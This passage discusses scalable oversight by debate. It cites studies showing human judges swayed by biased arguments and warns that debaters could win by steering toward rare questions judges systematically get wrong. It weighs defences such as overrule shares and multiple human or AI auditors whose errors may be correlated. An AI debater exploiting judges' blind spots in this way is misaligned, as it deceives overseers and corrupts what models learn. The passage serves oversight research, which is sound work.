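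This kind of persuasion works on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 119 of 188 human judges (63%) chose the side whose argument contained a cognitive bias, and only 29% could identify that side when asked afterwards. Among judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies, two of eight chose the biased side. Eight judges are too few to show that this method helps, but it would be easy to test whether auditors do better when told to look for contradictions between the verdict, the pointer and the condition.

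An auditor's usual error rate can also be misleading. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small number of mistakes by the judge can cause a large error in what a model learns. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes one way this could happen, in which debaters in training steer towards unusual questions that people answer badly. If people always get a certain kind of question wrong, and it makes up 0.5% of the questions they normally see, they will look 99.5% reliable, but a debater who asks only that kind will get a wrong answer every time.

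The post suggests letting the sceptical side overrule the human judge on a small, fixed share of questions. The other side can then win only with an argument that would still hold with that many errors, wherever they occur. But the share has to be a share of some set of questions. If that set is ordinary questions, debaters can still concentrate on the rare ones where people fail. If it is the questions that come up in debates, somebody has to know how often people get those wrong, and many of them have no known answers. Expert teams could check a sample, which would be expensive.

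Using several auditors is a simpler defence. If two auditors each notice half of all failures and their mistakes are independent, they notice 75% together, and the threshold falls from 20% to about 13%. If they miss the same failures, the second auditor adds nothing. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue similarly that dishonest debaters can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a jury of different judges may reduce this risk.

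Carro and colleagues tested juries after debates about science and technology. When human jurors' votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No form of voting significantly improved the accuracy of AI juries, and seven AI judges did no better than three.

Discussion among AI judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from several models, but not in panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. That drop could be due to chance. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). The mixed panels also gave each judge a different persona, so the mix of models may not explain all of the benefit. Each judge also had instructions to start from a true or false belief, which real auditors would not have.

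Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. Its best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the strongest judges shared most of their errors. Before paying for a second AI auditor, a developer should therefore give both auditors a set of deliberately empty falsification conditions and count how many of the first auditor's misses the second one catches.
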